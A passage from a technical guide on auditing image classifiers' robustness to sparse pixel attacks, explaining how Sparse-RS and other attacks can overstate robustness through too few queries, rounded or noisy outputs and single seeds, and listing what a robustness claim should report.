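The order of the attacks affects the amount of computation but should hardly affect the result. Running Sparse-RS last is inefficient for a network like sAT, against which it is the only effective attack, because the two gradient attacks first use 60,000 passes on nearly every image. Running Sparse-RS first would avoid most of this computation on the images it breaks.

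### How a random search can miss adversarial images

A random search can also make a network look more robust than it is. On the ImageNet transformer XCiT, Sparse-RS left 34.0% of images correctly classified with 100 pixels, while sAA left 14.7%, so a tester who used only Sparse-RS would have reported more than twice the robust accuracy.

Too few queries are one possible reason. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* predicts that only about one random swap in 500 lowers the margin after 1,000 steps, even if every new pixel gets the colour suggested by the gradient. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 queries in a row without any progress is

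$$\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^{1000}\approx 13.5\%$$

A long period without improvement doesn't show that the search has finished. It is safer to plot robust accuracy against the number of queries and check whether the curve is still falling at the end.

An audit may also overstate the robustness of an adversarially trained network if it uses settings chosen for ordinary ones. When the sAA program attacks robust networks, it starts Sparse-RS with larger swaps, setting α_init to 0.8 instead of 0.3, and replaces the margin with the cross-entropy. Zhong and Liu report that their tuned version is stronger than the original.

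The search also needs scores that change when a swap helps. Suppose a swap reduces the margin between a two-class model's raw scores from 12 to 10. The probability of the true class falls from 0.999994 to 0.99995. If the model returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, the tester sees 1.00 both times and Sparse-RS rejects the swap. The search can't accumulate small gains until the margin falls below about 5.3, when the output changes to 0.99. A tester with access to the model can avoid this by using its unrounded raw scores.

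ABS may cause a related problem because it returns nearly equal probabilities for images that don't resemble any digit. A search that minimises the difference between probabilities could choose pixels that make the image look less like any digit, without bringing it closer to being misclassified. If Sparse-RS used these probabilities, a search that used the underlying likelihoods instead might cause ABS to misclassify even more images.

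Rounding the input causes less trouble for Sparse-RS than for attacks that estimate gradients. Binary ABS ignores any change that leaves a pixel on the same side of mid-grey, so the tiny changes used to estimate a gradient usually have no effect. Sparse-RS sets pixels to full black or white, and rounding doesn't undo these changes.

Random outputs are harder to deal with. Suppose a defence adds noise to the reported margin, drawn uniformly between -0.5 and 0.5. The current image has a true margin of 2.0, but the search measured 1.5 and stored that value. A better candidate, with a true margin of 1.7, will give a reading between 1.2 and 2.2. The search rejects it 70% of the time, because it compares the candidate with an unusually low measurement. Averaging several readings helps, but halving the noise takes four times as many queries.

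Noise can also create false successes. If a model gets an image right 99.9% of the time, 10,000 queries will almost certainly produce at least one wrong answer. A tester who stops at the first wrong answer would count the attack as a success. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* rechecked every success with a fresh query and confirmed that the pixel count and colours were within the limits. For a randomised model, one fresh query isn't enough, so the tester has to estimate how often the model misclassifies the final image.

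An attack run with a single random seed can miss images that another seed would break, even if the overall score is stable. Over three seeds on the CIFAR-10 networks, the standard deviation for an earlier version of GRS was at most 0.55 points. Yet counting an image as broken if either of two runs succeeded lowered robust accuracy on sTRADES from 58.0% to 55.8%. On a network with L∞ training, it fell from 4.3% to 3.3%, so the second run broke nearly a quarter of the images that had survived the first.

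### What a claim should report

A claim of robustness to sparse changes is much easier to check if it includes the following:

- the number of test images, the accuracy before the attack, and the robust accuracy with its sampling error
- whether k counts pixels or features, and which values a changed pixel may take
- robust accuracy at several values of k, including small ones
- results from at least one strong gradient attack and one gradient-free attack, with the share of images that survive both
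- a result from an attack that played no part in training the model
- the settings, queries or iterations, and restarts of each attack, with a curve that shows whether more queries would still help
- which outputs the attack read, and how the tester handled any rounding or randomness
- a recheck of every success, and the altered images themselves, so that others can confirm them
- the model and its weights, so that others can try stronger attacks
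- the share of images with a certificate for the same k and the same way of counting, or a plain statement that the claim has no lower limit
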